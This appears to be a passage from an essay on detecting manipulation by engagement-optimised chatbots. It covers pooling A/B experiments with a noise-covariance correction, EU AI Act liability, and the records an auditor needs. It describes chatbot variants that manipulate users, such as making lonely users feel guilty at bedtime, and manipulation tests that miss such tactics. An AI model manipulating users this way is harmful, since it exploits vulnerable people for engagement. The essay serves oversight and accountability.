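An average can also hide serious effects on a few people. If a variant shifted 2% of its users by one standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average shift would be 0.02 standard deviations, smaller than the one Kalla found. The researchers also told the covert chatbot what to argue, whereas a company that selects for engagement may end up with tactics nobody would have thought to write down.

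### Pooling past experiments

Small effects are easier to find across many experiments than in one. A company that has run hundreds of A/B tests can check whether the variants that raised engagement also tended to raise a measure of harm. Netflix similarly pools experiments to find short-term metrics that predict long-term ones. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) explains why the obvious method can give the wrong answer.

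The obvious method is to plot each experiment's measured effect on engagement against its measured effect on harm, and see whether the points slope upwards. But both measurements come from the same users. If one group happens to contain more contented people, it will have a higher return rate and less regret, whatever the variant did. Over many experiments, these accidents produce a pattern that looks like a relationship between the variants' effects. On average,

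measured covariance = true covariance + noise covariance.

The noise covariance depends on how the two measures vary together across individual users, and it shrinks as the experiments get larger. In an example from Bibaut and colleagues, people who click more may also buy more, but making a page more like clickbait can increase clicks and reduce purchases. In small experiments, the correlation across users can hide the effect of product changes.

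Suppose that variants' true effects on return rate and on regret each have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, with a correlation of 0.5, so that engaging variants do tend to cause regret. The true covariance is 0.5 × 0.3², or 0.045. Luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points to each measurement. Users who return tend to have fewer regrets, so the errors have a correlation of −0.3 and a covariance of −0.3 × 0.5², or −0.075. The measured covariance is therefore −0.030, and the measured correlation is

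−0.030 / (0.3² + 0.5²) ≈ −0.09.

The company would conclude that engaging variants cause slightly less regret, and more experiments of the same size would only make it more confident. If none of the variants had any effect, the measured correlation would be −0.3.

The remedy is to estimate the noise from the whole user base and subtract it. In the example, this gives a covariance of −0.030 + 0.075 = 0.045 and variances of 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09, which restores the true correlation of 0.5. The method assumes that the two measures correlate among users in much the same way in every experiment. It also needs many experiments. With 100, the corrected covariance would have a standard error of about 0.034, too large to support a conclusion, while with 1,000 it would be about 0.011.

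Even Netflix's very large experiments have this problem. Bibaut and colleagues compared one short-term and one long-term metric across 96 pairs of treatment and control groups. The slope between the two metrics was about 50% steeper when they cut each experiment to 1 million users than when they cut it to 15 million. Subtracting the noise typically removed about 63% of the bias.

A company can avoid the false correlation by measuring harm with separate data. A variant's manipulation score comes from test conversations and its engagement gain comes from users, so the random errors in the two are unrelated and tend to weaken the correlation without reversing it. Comparing the two measures across variants would help show whether engagement gains go with manipulation in a real product, which neither the accounts of GPT-4o nor the published experiments establish. The company should include the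 variants it tried on users but did not launch, since the launched ones are a biased sample. The comparison will still miss manipulation that the test can't detect, and the scores will cover a narrow range because only variants that passed the gate reach the A/B test.

### Responsibility without intent

Suppose the checks show that the current release makes lonely users feel guilty when they say goodnight. No engineer wrote the prompt to do this, and the managers who chose the variant saw only that users came back at a good rate and that it passed the manipulation test. EU law covers part of this case.

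Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

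A company can't escape the ban just by showing that it had a different objective, because the ban also includes the word "effect". Under recital 29 in the Act's preamble, nobody needs to have intended the significant harm. The word "purposefully" leaves more room for argument, since a company could claim that nobody intended a tactic that emerged from A/B tests. That defence would probably be weaker if the company had seen evidence of the tactic and kept the variant in use. "Purposefully" doesn't appear in Article 5(1)(b), a separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. That ban could protect a child but might not protect an adult who is merely lonely.

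Both bans have the same harm threshold, which excludes a lot of manipulation. A hint that keeps someone chatting for three more messages changes their behaviour, and the company's own A/B test might prove it, but three more messages are not significant harm. Recital 29 refers to sufficiently important effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. A variant that gradually led an isolated user to stop treatment or spend their savings would be much more likely to meet the threshold.

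The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses manipulation before it causes harm. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation, to run rigorous, state-of-the-art evaluations, and to gather information after release. But the code sets no maximum rate of manipulation, and it defines the risk as strategic influence on large populations or powerful decision-makers, which does not clearly cover a chatbot that makes users feel guilty at bedtime.

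The code also mainly covers models, while many product variants differ only in their system prompts, which can have a large effect. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* reports on a study led by the Oxford Internet Institute, in which researchers recreated an X feature that uses Grok to explain posts. Grok was more supportive of pro-life posts than of pro-choice ones. The researchers removed X's instructions one by one and traced the imbalance to a single instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary", which may have been written without abortion in mind.

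Nobody can foresee the effect of every sentence in a prompt, but a company can measure many of these effects, and holding back 2% of users costs little compared with building 40 variants a month. A company that selects for engagement, knows its manipulation test is imperfect and never checks the result is taking a risk with its users, whatever its engineers intended. If liability depended only on what a company knew, companies would have a reason not to check, since plaintiffs can use records of harm in court. Basing liability on effects weakens that incentive.

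### Records for an outside reviewer

A reviewer, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, has to be able to reconstruct how the company arrived at its release. The reviewer would need

- the variant log and the decision rule, with proof that the company wrote the rule before it saw the results;
- the system prompt, model version and settings of every variant, so that the reviewer can rerun it and remove instructions one at a time;
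- the manipulation score of every variant and the A/B result of every variant that users tried, including those the company discarded;
- the held-out items and sealed results, the checks of the judge against human ratings, and the miss rates for planted variants;
- testers' written objections, with the name of anyone who overruled them and the reasons;
- the holdback, survey and pooled results, with the date on which managers first saw each of them;
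- complaints and reports of harm, linked to the variant that the person was using at the time.

The reviewer can separate the effect of selection from the effect of training by using the scores of the discarded variants from several releases. The public accounts of HH don't give enough information to do this. The reviewer can also use the dates to check whether managers acted on what they knew.

Some of these records contain private conversations, so the reviewer should read them on the company's systems, with names removed. The company should also store the discarded variants, because a reviewer who finds a new tactic will want to test all of them for it.
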